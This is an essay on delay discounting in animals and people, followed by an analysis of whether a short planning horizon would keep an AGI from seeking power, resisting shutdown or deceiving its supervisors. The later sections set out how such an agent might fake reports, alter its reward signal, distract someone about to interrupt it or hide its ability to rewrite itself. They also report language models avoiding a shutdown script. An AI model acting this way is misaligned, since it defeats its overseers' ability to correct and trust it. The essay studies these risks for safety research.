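The last row differs from the rest by a factor of more than 100,000, and it is the only one in which nobody actually waited.

Rosati and colleagues therefore gave humans the apes' task. Participants picked a favourite snack, such as raisins or M&M's, and chose between two pieces now and six pieces after two minutes. They waited on 19 percent of trials, while chimpanzees in their first session waited on 72 percent. When both amounts were available immediately, the two species chose the larger one about equally often (78 percent for humans and 89 percent for chimpanzees), so the humans did want the extra food.

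The human participants may have wanted the food less. Adults who can buy a whole bag of M&M's afterwards have little reason to wait for four, and Rosati and colleagues accept that the two species may have differed in their desire for food and in how burdensome they found waiting. People were more willing to wait for money. Another group, choosing between 20 cents now and 60 cents in two minutes, waited on 57 percent of trials. They still gave up the extra 40 cents almost half the time, even though, based on the questionnaire, they would be expected to wait 172 days to turn $20 into $60.

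In *Are people really more patient than other animals?*, Jimura, Myerson and colleagues (2009) used real drinks as rewards instead of money or snacks. People discounted the drinks much more steeply than they discount money in questionnaires. So a good part of the gap between species seems to come from the difference between waiting for a reward and answering a question about one.

### The same people on two timescales

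The best evidence on this comes from Lukinova and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*. They had 63 students in Shanghai choose between four coins immediately and various amounts later. The coins were converted to real money. In one task, the delays were in seconds, and students who chose the later coins had to watch a clock until they came. In another, the delays were in days, and the students went home and received an electronic transfer if they had chosen to wait in the trial drawn for payment.

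A third task used tones instead of words. A tone's pitch indicated the number of coins and its pulse rate indicated the delay in seconds, so students had to learn the options from experience, as animals do.

Lukinova and colleagues give the average natural logarithm of k for each task. Value halves at a delay of 1/k, so the typical half-value delay is e raised to the negative of that average.

| Task | Mean log k | Delay at which value halves |
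|---|---|---|
| Seconds, tones | −3.20 per second | 24.5 seconds |
| Seconds, words | −3.49 per second | 32.8 seconds |
| Days, words | −3.95 per day | 51.9 days |

The half-value delays for the two tasks with words differ by a factor of about 137,000. The paper converts the figure for days into seconds as −14.86, but the correct result is −15.32. The printed number comes from starting with −3.49, the average for the other task. The error makes the gap slightly smaller but doesn't affect the conclusion.

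Students who were impatient in one task tended to be impatient in the others. The rank correlation was 0.76 between the two tasks in seconds, 0.54 between the tasks in seconds and days that both used words, and 0.36 between the task with tones and the task in days. Some people do seem to be more patient than others across tasks, but how patient a person is, measured in seconds, depends almost entirely on the task.

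One explanation is that people look at the number and ignore the unit, treating 10 days like 10 seconds. Lukinova and colleagues tested this by giving another 16 people choices in days and in weeks. They treated one week much like seven days, which counts against the explanation. However, most people have far more practice converting weeks into days than days into seconds.

People may instead judge a delay against other delays they have recently experienced. When students switched from delays of days to delays of seconds, they chose the later coins more often in the first few trials, then settled into their usual impatience. Boredom probably matters too, because people have to sit through a 30-second wait but can do other things while waiting 30 days for a payment. Students in the seconds task couldn't spend the coins until after the session, so eagerness to spend them can't explain their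 impatience.

### Monkeys that forage well

Monkeys also look more or less patient depending on the task. Blanchard and Hayden gave four monkeys a standard choice task and a foraging task in the same sessions. In the foraging task, staying in a "patch" gave juice after 0.6 seconds, but a little less each time. If the monkey left, it had to wait 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds without juice before it could start on a fresh patch.

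The monkeys left patches at close to the best time, although a steep discounter should stay far too long because leaving delays the next reward. On a standardised scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, predictions from optimal foraging theory were off by at most 0.19 for each monkey. Predictions based on each monkey's discount rate, k, from the choice task were off by 0.67 to 1.07. The monkeys also didn't stay longer in patches on days when they were more impatient than usual in the choice task.

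In another task, described in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) let three monkeys taste a sequence of five rewards half a second apart, then choose whether to repeat it or take a familiar alternative. The monkeys valued a sequence more when its large reward came last. No positive k can produce this preference. With k at 0.5 per second, for example, a reward that comes two seconds later should have lost half its value. Memory may be responsible, since the end of the sequence was freshest when the monkey chose.

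Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, disagree that animals show a different kind of patience when foraging. Their rats generally stayed in a patch two to four harvests too long. In one experiment, the researchers moved three seconds of delay from after the reward to before it, without changing the length of a harvest. The rats then left the patch about two harvests earlier. An animal that cared only about its long-run rate of reward would have behaved the same in both conditions.

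A weighted sum of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow, best described the rats' behaviour in both tasks. This is the smallest version of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's group of learners with different discount factors, since it has only two learners. For three of the eight rats tested on both tasks, the curve fitted to foraging predicted choices better than the curve fitted to the choices themselves. For every rat, the curve fitted to foraging predicted foraging better than the curve fitted to choices.

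Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no link between the tasks partly because their models of the choice task counted only the next reward. When Kane and colleagues counted all future rewards, the estimated discounting became less steep and the fit to choices improved. But for six of the eight rats, the new estimates predicted foraging worse than the old ones. I think the two-curve model describes rats decently, but I wouldn't assume that it would correct the predictions for Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys.

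### The delay after the reward

In many choice experiments, waiting for a larger reward does not delay the next trial. Blanchard and Hayden kept every trial at six seconds by adding a blank period after the reward, then left one more second before the next trial. For example, a monkey might choose between 100 microlitres of juice after 1 second, followed by 5 blank seconds, and 200 microlitres after 5 seconds, followed by 1 blank second. Either way, the next trial starts after seven seconds. The larger reward gives twice as much juice per second, so a monkey trying to get the most juice should always choose it.

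Now suppose the monkey ignores the blank period. The smaller reward then seems to bring 100 microlitres every 2 seconds, or 50 per second, and the larger one 200 every 6 seconds, or 33 per second. The monkey takes the smaller reward and looks impatient, even though it isn't discounting. In this example, it will make the same mistake if it counts less than 22 percent of the blank period.

Monkeys seem to make a similar mistake. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes an experiment in which the period after the reward was the same for both options and ranged from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys' choices fitted a model in which they tried to maximise juice per second but underestimated this period. The paper explains this by proposing that animals attend most closely while they can still influence the outcome, and less closely once the reward has arrived. In other experiments, animals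 looked more patient when a cue or a small extra reward marked the end of the period after the reward.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* points out that misjudged time alone can't explain the monkeys' choices, because animals judge intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately in other tasks. Kane and colleagues' rats also noticed the delay after the reward, and left patches earlier when it grew from 3 seconds to 12. In the choice task, a longer wait before the reward still put the rats off when it didn't reduce their overall rate of reward, but about a third less than when it did.

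### Discounting as reward per second

An animal that maximises reward per unit of time will appear to discount hyperbolically. Suppose it spends a time T between one opportunity and the next and gets nothing during that time. If it then takes a reward A that requires a wait of D, its rate of reward is A/(T + D). An immediate reward of V would give a rate of V/T. The delayed reward is worth the V that makes these two rates equal:

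V = A/(1 + D/T)

This is Mazur's formula with k = 1/T. Sutlief and colleagues derive it as part of a more general result, which also explains the 1 in the formula as the time between opportunities divided by itself. An animal with 10 seconds between opportunities would value a reward 10 seconds away at half its size. With a minute between opportunities, the same reward would keep 86 percent of its value.

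The general formula also covers rewards that the animal could be collecting elsewhere. If it earns reward at a rate of ρ (rho) during the time between opportunities, and has to give that up while it waits, then:

V = (A − ρD)/(1 + D/T)

With A = 10, D and T both 10 seconds, and ρ = 0.2 per second, the delayed reward is worth 4 instead of 5. Very long waits can have a negative value, so the animal should refuse them even though they end in a reward. Sutlief and colleagues use the ρD term to explain why people look more patient than animals. A person who chooses to receive money in a month keeps earning and eating in the meantime, so the term drops out. A monkey in a laboratory usually can't do anything else while it waits.

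The account also partly explains preference reversals. In the earlier example k was 0.5, which corresponds to T = 2 seconds. If the smaller reward takes 1 second, it yields 0.67 per second and the larger one yields 0.44. If the smaller one takes 10 seconds, the rates are 0.17 and 0.22. The animal therefore gets the most reward by choosing the smaller one in the first case and the larger one in the second.

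But those are two different environments, one with short waits and the other with long ones. An animal that has already waited nine of the ten seconds is still in the environment with long waits. Waiting six more seconds for an extra reward of 2 earns 0.33 per second, which is more than it can get by starting again, so it should stick with the larger reward. Maximising reward per second therefore doesn't justify switching in the middle of a wait. It doesn't explain the choices of Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons either, because with trials fixed at 60 seconds the larger reward always gave the higher rate.

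Sutlief and colleagues agree that animals fall short of the best rate, and propose that they underweight the time spent outside the option they are considering. For example, an animal might choose between a reward of 2.5 after 2.5 seconds and a reward of 5 after 8.5 seconds, with 6 unrewarded seconds between opportunities. The larger reward gives the better rate, 0.34 per second against 0.29. An animal that perceives the 6 seconds as 2 would calculate 0.48 for the larger reward and 0.56 for the smaller, and pick the smaller reward. The same animal would do well when it only has to accept or refuse a single offer, because it can compare the rate of the offer with the rate elsewhere without knowing how much time it spends on each. Animals are close to optimal when accepting or refusing single offers, and too impatient when choosing between two delayed rewards.

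If k is 1/T, it should change when an experimenter changes the time between opportunities. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* reports that the monkeys' apparent discounting clearly depended on the length of the delay after the reward, but that earlier studies of the time between trials had found a weaker dependence. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, people were also able to adapt their discounting to increase their total gain when they chose repeatedly between 5 yen soon and 20 yen later and waited through the real delays.

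The account is less useful for hypothetical questions about money. To explain a half-value delay of 52 days, T would have to be 52 days, and it is hard to identify an event that recurs at that interval.

### Why humans might wait longer

Some of the human advantage may still be real. Language is an obvious possible explanation, because a sentence can describe a reward next month more easily than a tone can. In Lukinova and colleagues' experiment, however, replacing words with tones made little difference to how steeply the students discounted. But this tested only the effect of describing the options in words. Students choosing by tone could still talk to themselves, so the results don't show how patient humans would be without language.

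Money also helps make people patient, since participants waited for cents but not for snacks. Unlike six grape halves, money can be stored, exchanged for almost anything and received in very large amounts. But Lukinova and colleagues used money on both timescales and still found a 137,000-fold difference, so money alone can't be enough to make people patient.

Another possibility is that humans are better at imagining the future. As with Byrnes's sweater, a thought such as "I'm gonna go to the gym so that I can get ripped" can be rewarding now because it includes the distant result. This explanation fits the choices about days better than those about seconds, where the only things to imagine were a clock and some coins. Rosati and colleagues suggest that patience may have evolved before planning, since an animal that can't wait has little use for plans. They propose that the common ancestor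 of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos could already wait for food, and that chimpanzees became more patient than bonobos because they live where fruit is less reliable and must work harder for food.

Byrnes isn't sure that humans inherit weaker discounting than other animals, but suspects that if they do, it is because humans are smarter and their plans more often work out as predicted. This explanation makes sense if γ reflects the chance that a reward survives each step. A half-life of 52 days would correspond to a 1.3 percent chance of failure per day, which is plausible for many plans. A half-life of 33 seconds would correspond to a 2.1 percent chance of failure per second, but participants in the experiment had no reason to think the risk of losing their coins was that high. Better plans might explain why humans can be more patient than monkeys, but not why the same person is so impatient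 when delays are measured in seconds.

### What choices reveal about γ

We may not be able to infer the γ of the brain's learning directly from k. Monkeys' half-value delays of roughly 1 to 6 seconds are close to the half-lives measured in dopamine neurons, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The monkeys' k comes from a task in which neglecting the blank period would make any animal look impatient, and it did not predict the same monkeys' foraging.

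A hyperbola doesn't correspond to a single γ. A group of learners with different discount factors could produce this curve, and so could an animal that doesn't discount but maximises its rate of reward. We therefore can't determine which of these produced the curve just from choices that fit it.

No single γ can describe human discounting. An exponential discounter with a half-life of 33 seconds has a γ of 0.979 per second, while one with a half-life of 52 days has a γ of 0.99999985 per second, and the same students would need both. At 0.979 per second, less than a billionth of a reward's value would be left after 20 minutes, so a person who accepts a payment next month can't be relying on value that has travelled back one second at a time at that rate. The choice must involve a slower learner, an imagined future or some other way past the horizon.

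Choices are therefore better evidence that value reaches far than that it doesn't. Someone who gives up money today for more money in 52 days must give some weight to that later date, but refusing to wait 30 seconds could be due to boredom, misjudging the time or having something better to do, as well as a short horizon. Taken alone, the half of Lukinova and colleagues' evidence that used a clock would make the students look incapable of planning for next week.

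## What a short horizon would and would not prevent

Suppose discounting in a brain-like AGI works just as it does on the simple chain. Value shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, and no planning, recalled event, slower learner or anything else carries it past the horizon. Many of the plans that worry safety researchers would bring reward only after a long time, so this AGI would have little reason to attempt them.

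### Investments that pay late

Consider a plan that costs an agent c in lost reward now and brings an extra reward of g per step, starting after d steps and never ending. The plan might be to acquire more computers or to disable a shutdown mechanism. It is worthwhile if:

γᵈ g/(1−γ) > c

The left side is the value of a steady reward delayed by d steps. With c = 10, g = 1 and d = 100, the gains are worth about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9 and about 37 at γ = 0.99. The impatient agent rejects the plan and the patient one accepts it, even though they have the same reward function and beliefs about the world. The decision changes at about γ = 0.983.

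| γ | Value of the gains when d = 100 | Longest delay at which the plan pays | Gain per step needed when d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | none | 38,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 13 steps | 84 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 229 steps | 0.27 |
| 0.999 | 905 | about 4,600 steps | 0.011 |

At γ = 0.9, the plan never pays, because its gains are worth only 10 even if they start at once.

The bound limits learned wants as well as plans. At γ = 0.9, computing power that leads to a reward of 1 a hundred steps later has a learned value of about 0.00003, so it barely attracts the agent. If the agent works out the consequences of acquiring computing power, it finds that the discounted reward is too small to justify the effort.

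The main advantage of this bound is that the designer doesn't have to list the dangerous plans in advance or work out what the agent has come to value. If the rewards are limited in size, the bound holds even for a badly chosen reward function.

### Agents with a cutoff

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a hard time limit on its planning instead of a discount. The agent learns a model of the world but chooses its actions by planning in an altered version of that model that ends after N steps. It keeps acting indefinitely and makes a new N-step plan at every step. If N is 50, a gain that starts after 100 steps has no weight, even if it is a million per step, whereas a large enough gain could overcome a discount.

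Holtman gives three reasons why a short horizon might help. The agent never starts building capabilities that pay off only after N steps, so overseers can more easily foresee where its actions lead. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And in an all-out fight, humans could exploit the agent's short-sightedness.

Holtman says only that myopia "can be interesting as a safety feature". Holtman also discusses a related agent with an emergency stop button and describes failures that can happen in almost any agent that learns while it acts. An error in the agent's model of the world may make a damaging action look best, or random exploration may produce a dangerous action. No technique provably reduces these risks to zero, so Holtman recommends redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, and a short horizon could be one of those mechanisms.

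The cutoff also applies to each plan separately, not to everything the agent does over its lifetime. Suppose a small server pays for itself within 40 steps. An agent that plans 50 steps ahead will buy one every 40 steps and own 250 after 10,000 steps.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that avoids this kind of accumulation because its life is divided into episodes and it maximises only the reward in the current one. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. Gaining power in the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising, however quickly it could do so.

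BoMAI's design works only if the agent believes that nothing outside its sealed room can affect its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) explains how that belief might fail. In the agent's experience, the reward the operator gives has always matched the number the computer stores. An agent that takes the stored number to be its reward might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the number. The theory guarantees only that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious, as its model of the world improves. The algorithm is also intractable, so nobody could run it as written.

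### What an agent would pay to stay switched on

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) uses an agent whose goal is to discover facts to illustrate how patience can motivate an agent to prevent its own shutdown. To be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. But if it would otherwise be shut down after step 1, the same preference gives it a reason to forgo those 50 facts and spend step 1 preventing the shutdown, so that it can find 101 at step 2.

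An exponential discounter has this preference if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9, it would give up almost 91 facts to prevent the shutdown.

Thornley proves a general version for any agent that is at least "minimally patient", meaning that in at least one case it accepts less now for more later. The proof assumes that the agent can compare any two options and has consistent preferences. In some cases, such an agent will sacrifice something now to prevent or cause its shutdown, depending on whether it prefers carrying on or being shut down. If it is indifferent, it will do either. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice.

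Thornley says that training impatient agents "seems promising", but that impatience makes them less useful. An agent with no patience would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". Thornley's key question is whether humans can make sure that interfering with the shutdown button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

By the investment inequality, if staying on is worth at most 1 per step, the agent will give up at most γᵈ/(1−γ) in immediate reward to avoid being switched off d steps later.

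| Steps until shutdown | Most it would pay at γ = 0.9 | Most it would pay at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 37 |

Steep discounting does much more to prevent resistance to a distant shutdown than to one that is about to happen. An agent with γ = 0.9 would do almost nothing to stop an engineer who plans to switch it off in 100 steps, but it might resist when the engineer reaches for the switch.

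*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether results like Thornley's show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. An agent's default preferences may differ from its preferences after a request. For example, Thorstad's dog wants to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI could likewise want to finish its task and still stop when told to, without being short-sighted. Thorstad also argues that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, such as human welfare, so an agent with such goals might have good reason to accept shutdown if its own actions were about to cause one.

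Thornley doubts that anyone can yet train this kind of obedience reliably. The agent might learn to avoid only the specific kinds of interference it saw in training, or its reluctance might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity. Impatience would help with the second problem by making opportunities in the distant future less tempting.

### Power at every discount rate

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known mathematical theory of why agents with different goals might seek power. It defines the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, and scales the measure to represent reward per step.

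For example, suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, where the average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. In this example, the agent with a choice has more power at every γ between 0 and 1.

A lower γ reduces how much the extra power is worth. Without the scaling, the difference of 1/6 per step becomes a difference in value of γ/(6(1−γ)), which is 0.17 at γ = 0.5, 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a low γ still benefits from having the choice, but it will give up much less to get it.

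Turner and colleagues also prove that certain actions are optimal for most reward functions. In their main example, an agent can go left or right. The right branch contains a copy of the left branch and one extra place to stay. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards between matching states makes right better, so left is better for at most half of the rearranged reward functions. The argument doesn't depend on γ, and right has a strict advantage at every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, if all the rewards are drawn in the same way, left and right are equally likely to be best.

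This result requires a strict symmetry that few environments have. Turner and colleagues prove a broader result about shutdown, but only for agents that maximise average reward without discounting. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They give no comparable result for agents that discount steeply in realistic environments, so their work doesn't establish whether such agents would resist shutdown.

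*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from results about most rearrangements of a reward function, because designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

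Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that γ can also affect which actions count as seeking power. A greedy agent may seek short-term power where a far-sighted one would seek long-term power. Suppose one door gives an agent a choice of ten states for a single step, then sends it to a fixed state forever. A second door leads through one fixed state, then gives the agent a permanent choice of ten. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the first door offers a power of 0.87 at γ = 0.1, and the second offers 0.54. At γ = 0.9, the two figures are reversed.

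A short-sighted AGI might have no interest in controlling a data centre next year but a strong interest in controlling the room it is in now. For example, it might lock a door or distract the person who is about to interrupt it.

Turner's thesis also shows how to transfer incentives from one discount rate to another. A simple construction illustrates the idea. Let V(s) be the value that a patient agent gives to situation s, and let s′ be the situation it would choose next. Now give an impatient agent with discount factor γ′ this reward:

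R′(s) = V(s) − γ′V(s′)

The impatient agent's values equal V, the patient agent's values, so both agents make the same choices. If the impatient agent's discount factor γ′ is 0, its reward is the patient agent's value. A low γ therefore keeps an agent short-sighted only if the reward doesn't already include a forecast. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the reward does include one, because the hardwired reward reflects any future prospects that the hardwired part can detect.

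### Large payoffs, short routes and cheap plans

A large enough gain can make a distant investment worthwhile even for an agent with a short horizon. At γ = 0.9, a plan that gives up 10 units of reward now and raises reward only after 100 steps needs a gain of about 38,000 per step from then on. A designer can rule out such plans by capping the reward, since the longest worthwhile delay grows only with the logarithm of the gain.

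Discounting is less able to rule out plans that take only a few steps. At γ = 0.9, a permanent gain of 2 reward per step outweighs an immediate loss of 10 if the gain starts within 6 steps, and a permanent gain of 100 per step does so if it starts within 43. If weak security lets an agent take control of something valuable in five steps, even steep discounting may not prevent it.

The agent may also lose very little reward by carrying out the plan. If the original plan lost it 0.0001 instead of 10, an agent with γ = 0.9 would accept the plan, because its gains are worth 0.0003. A computer program can send an email or copy a file at almost no loss. Spending time on a plan does reduce reward if the agent could be earning it in the meantime. At γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 per step and stops work for ten steps loses 6.5 in discounted reward. But an idle agent, or one that can do several things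 at once, avoids this loss.

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, gives an example of a short route to resisting shutdown. Thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Asking the models to comply with the shutdown reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

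Researchers at Google DeepMind later stopped three leading models from resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions may have caused much of the resistance. Whatever the cause, the models only had to resist briefly to get to the next problem, so a horizon of a few dozen steps would have been long enough to make resisting worthwhile.

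### Many actions in a short time

A related difficulty is that even a one-minute horizon leaves room for quite elaborate plans if the machine acts quickly. A machine that acts 1,000 times a second can take 60,000 actions in a minute, as many as a person acting once a second would take in almost 17 hours.

The designer could instead fix the horizon in steps. On this machine, a horizon of 100 steps would last a tenth of a second, which is too short to get an answer from a person and often too short to get one from a website. If the machine were slowed down, a horizon long enough to be useful would contain fewer actions, but the designer would give up much of the advantage of using a machine.

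Some routes to power take a long time no matter how fast the agent thinks, because they require building factories, shipping hardware, or changing people's minds. A one-minute horizon would exclude the benefits of nearly all of these. It would do much less to prevent an agent from breaking into a computer or copying itself, because a fast agent might finish either within the minute. A designer would need to estimate how long the shortest dangerous route would take, in real time as well as in steps. BoMAI's sealed room is meant to block the fast routes physically, so that the designer doesn't have to make this estimate.

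### Valuing the wrong thing close to the reward

The AGI in the example gets reward when a supervisor marks a task as well done, and it could submit a report that hides flaws just before the mark. Even at γ = 0.5, TD learning gives that report almost the full value of the reward if the supervisor is easily fooled. Computing power acquired 100 steps earlier gets almost none. Steep discounting limits how far before the reward the AGI learns to value things, but it doesn't distinguish honest work from deception when both come just before the reward.

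A short horizon can even favour deception. Suppose careful work takes 20 steps and always earns a mark worth 1, while a fake takes 3 steps and fools the supervisor half the time.

| | Careful work | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

In the example, the AGI fakes the work if γ is below about 0.96, so a designer who wanted careful work would have to keep γ above that threshold. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general problem. When an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, γ = 1 favours the strategy most likely to succeed, however long it takes. A γ close enough to 1 selects the shortest of the most successful strategies, but a smaller γ can favour a faster strategy that fails more often.

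Even with a low γ, an AGI that can change the number recording its reward has a reason to do so, because it may get the benefit on the next step. It has little reason to spend years defending the altered signal from humans.

A supporter could reply that short horizons are meant to limit the damage from a bad reward function, not to correct it. An AGI that fakes reports a few steps at a time is easier to catch than one that spends a year preparing to deceive its supervisors. *MONA* (2025) proposes a short-sighted training method that also targets reward hacking that takes several steps. But this defense works only if people notice the faked reports before those reports cause serious harm.

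### Indifference to late harm

The discount applies to penalties as well as rewards. Suppose an action brings a reward of 0.001 now and causes damage 200 steps later, for which the agent receives a penalty of one million. At γ = 0.9, the penalty counts for only about 0.0007, so the agent takes the action. At γ = 0.99, it counts for about 134,000.

A short horizon weakens deterrence. If inspectors check for faked reports every 100 steps and impose a penalty of 1,000, an agent that has just been inspected discounts the next penalty to about 0.03 at γ = 0.9. A much larger penalty would restore the deterrent, but it would also give the agent more reason to interfere with an imminent inspection.

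A short horizon also gives an agent less reason to avoid irreversible damage. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so their theory suggests that most reward functions favour leaving it intact. But the value of keeping options open shrinks as γ falls, whether the options come from power over people or from an unbroken vase. In the earlier example with two states, losing the choice lowers the value by 16.5 at γ = 0.99 and by only 0.17 at γ = 0.5.

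Holtman's point about mistakes in the reward function has the same drawback, because a short-sighted agent ignores correct views of the distant future as well as wrong ones. Even if programmers carefully specified that poisoning a river is bad, the agent would ignore this if the poison took longer than N steps to reach the water.

An agent with a short horizon will still avoid delayed harm if a person or another system predicts the harm and penalises the agent immediately. But this only works for harms that the overseer can foresee. A short horizon would prevent the agent from deliberately planning a distant disaster, but the agent could still cause one as a side effect of pursuing near-term reward.

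### Training that looks further ahead than the learner

Setting a learner's γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that it will behave short-sightedly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
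|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current reward by 0.5 but reduces the next one by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return only if γ is above 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. In this test, defecting is the desired behaviour because it shows the agent is ignoring the future.

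Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training process called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still had a γ of 0.

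The outer process doesn't use the learner's γ. It compares learners by their reward at the end of each interval, and a learner that has been cooperating tends to have a higher reward. Shorter intervals, which give the outer process more chances to select, made cooperation more common. Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that learners that cooperate now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so the process selects them because they benefit from that earlier choice.

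Q-learning, a common method that learns a value for each action, failed even without an outer process. It cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. Because the learner tended to repeat its actions, its experience of cooperating came mostly after it had cooperated, and its experience of defecting mostly after it had defected. This made cooperating look better than it was at any single step.

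The proposed remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited a different learner. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without the outer process. But with only ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could become more accurate either by predicting users better or by making them more predictable. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and drove some types of user away faster. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained this way changed users more than ordinary recommenders with the same accuracy did. Moving learners between environments did not solve the problem in this simulation.

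These small simulations were designed to reward influencing the future, so they don't show how often the problem would arise in a large AI system. They do show that γ alone doesn't set the horizon of a training process. If a company tests several versions of an AI for a month and keeps the one that earns the most, it selects for effects that take up to a month to appear, whatever γ each version uses. Natural selection may have done something similar to animals, since it favours behaviour that is beneficial over a lifetime, even if the animal's own learning only accounts for rewards seconds ahead.

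### Agents at odds with their later selves

An AGI that discounted hyperbolically would reverse its preferences as the pigeons did. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday the agent will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. By Tuesday it values the 16 at its full 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16.

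An agent that foresees this reversal has a reason to control its future self, perhaps by making a commitment it can't later break. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest more drastic options, such as reducing the future self's intelligence and resources or corrupting the information it receives. The weakened future self might then follow the earlier plan because it knows its past self was better at making decisions.

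The agent could also rewrite its own preferences. In Miller and Yampolskiy's solution, it changes the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1 and the rewards are still worth 8 and 10, so it waits for the 30.

This change also lengthens the agent's horizon. Before the change, a reward loses half its value at a delay of one day. The half-value delay m days after the change is 1 + m days, so after 100 days it is 101 days. Like Hutter's power discounting, the new rule makes the agent more patient as it gets older. An AGI that looked safely short-sighted in testing could therefore give itself a much longer horizon just to keep to its own plans.

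Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an AGI might not change itself immediately. It might be unable to, or might prefer not to alter its goals. It might also wait until humans no longer controlled it, to avoid revealing that it could rewrite itself. They recommend that programmers choose time-consistent preferences for it if they can.

An exponential discounter has no motive to restrain its future self, because its preference between two future rewards never reverses as they approach.

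An agent with a short horizon could still change its goals by mistake. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that discount exponentially but sometimes choose slightly worse actions than the best available. The paper shows that if such an agent can freely modify itself, its performance may get exponentially worse over time. In the worst case, the loss of future value after t steps is roughly ε/γᵗ⁻¹, where ε is the largest error the agent makes in a single choice. The loss can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the most value the agent could ever have.

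A lower γ makes this happen faster, again because the agent is indifferent to late harm. With ε = 0.01, the loss reaches its maximum after about 67 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 917 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, a change that will ruin the agent's goals in 67 steps now counts as an error of only 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept it.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that use the wrong discount factor but always choose the action they judge best. Their result for imperfect agents describes the worst case, and they assume that the agent can modify itself at any time and that no human can correct it.

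## What steep discounting costs, and attempts to avoid the cost

In plain TD learning, γ determines both how much value reaches an early predictor and how much weight the agent gives a late reward, so a designer can't lower one without lowering the other.

### One number, two effects

In the simple chain, a predictor k steps before a reward R has a learned value of γᵏR. An agent deciding at that step whether to work for the reward also values it at γᵏR. So if γ is low enough to make the monkey's switch nearly worthless, the monkey will also be unwilling to work for juice ten steps away.

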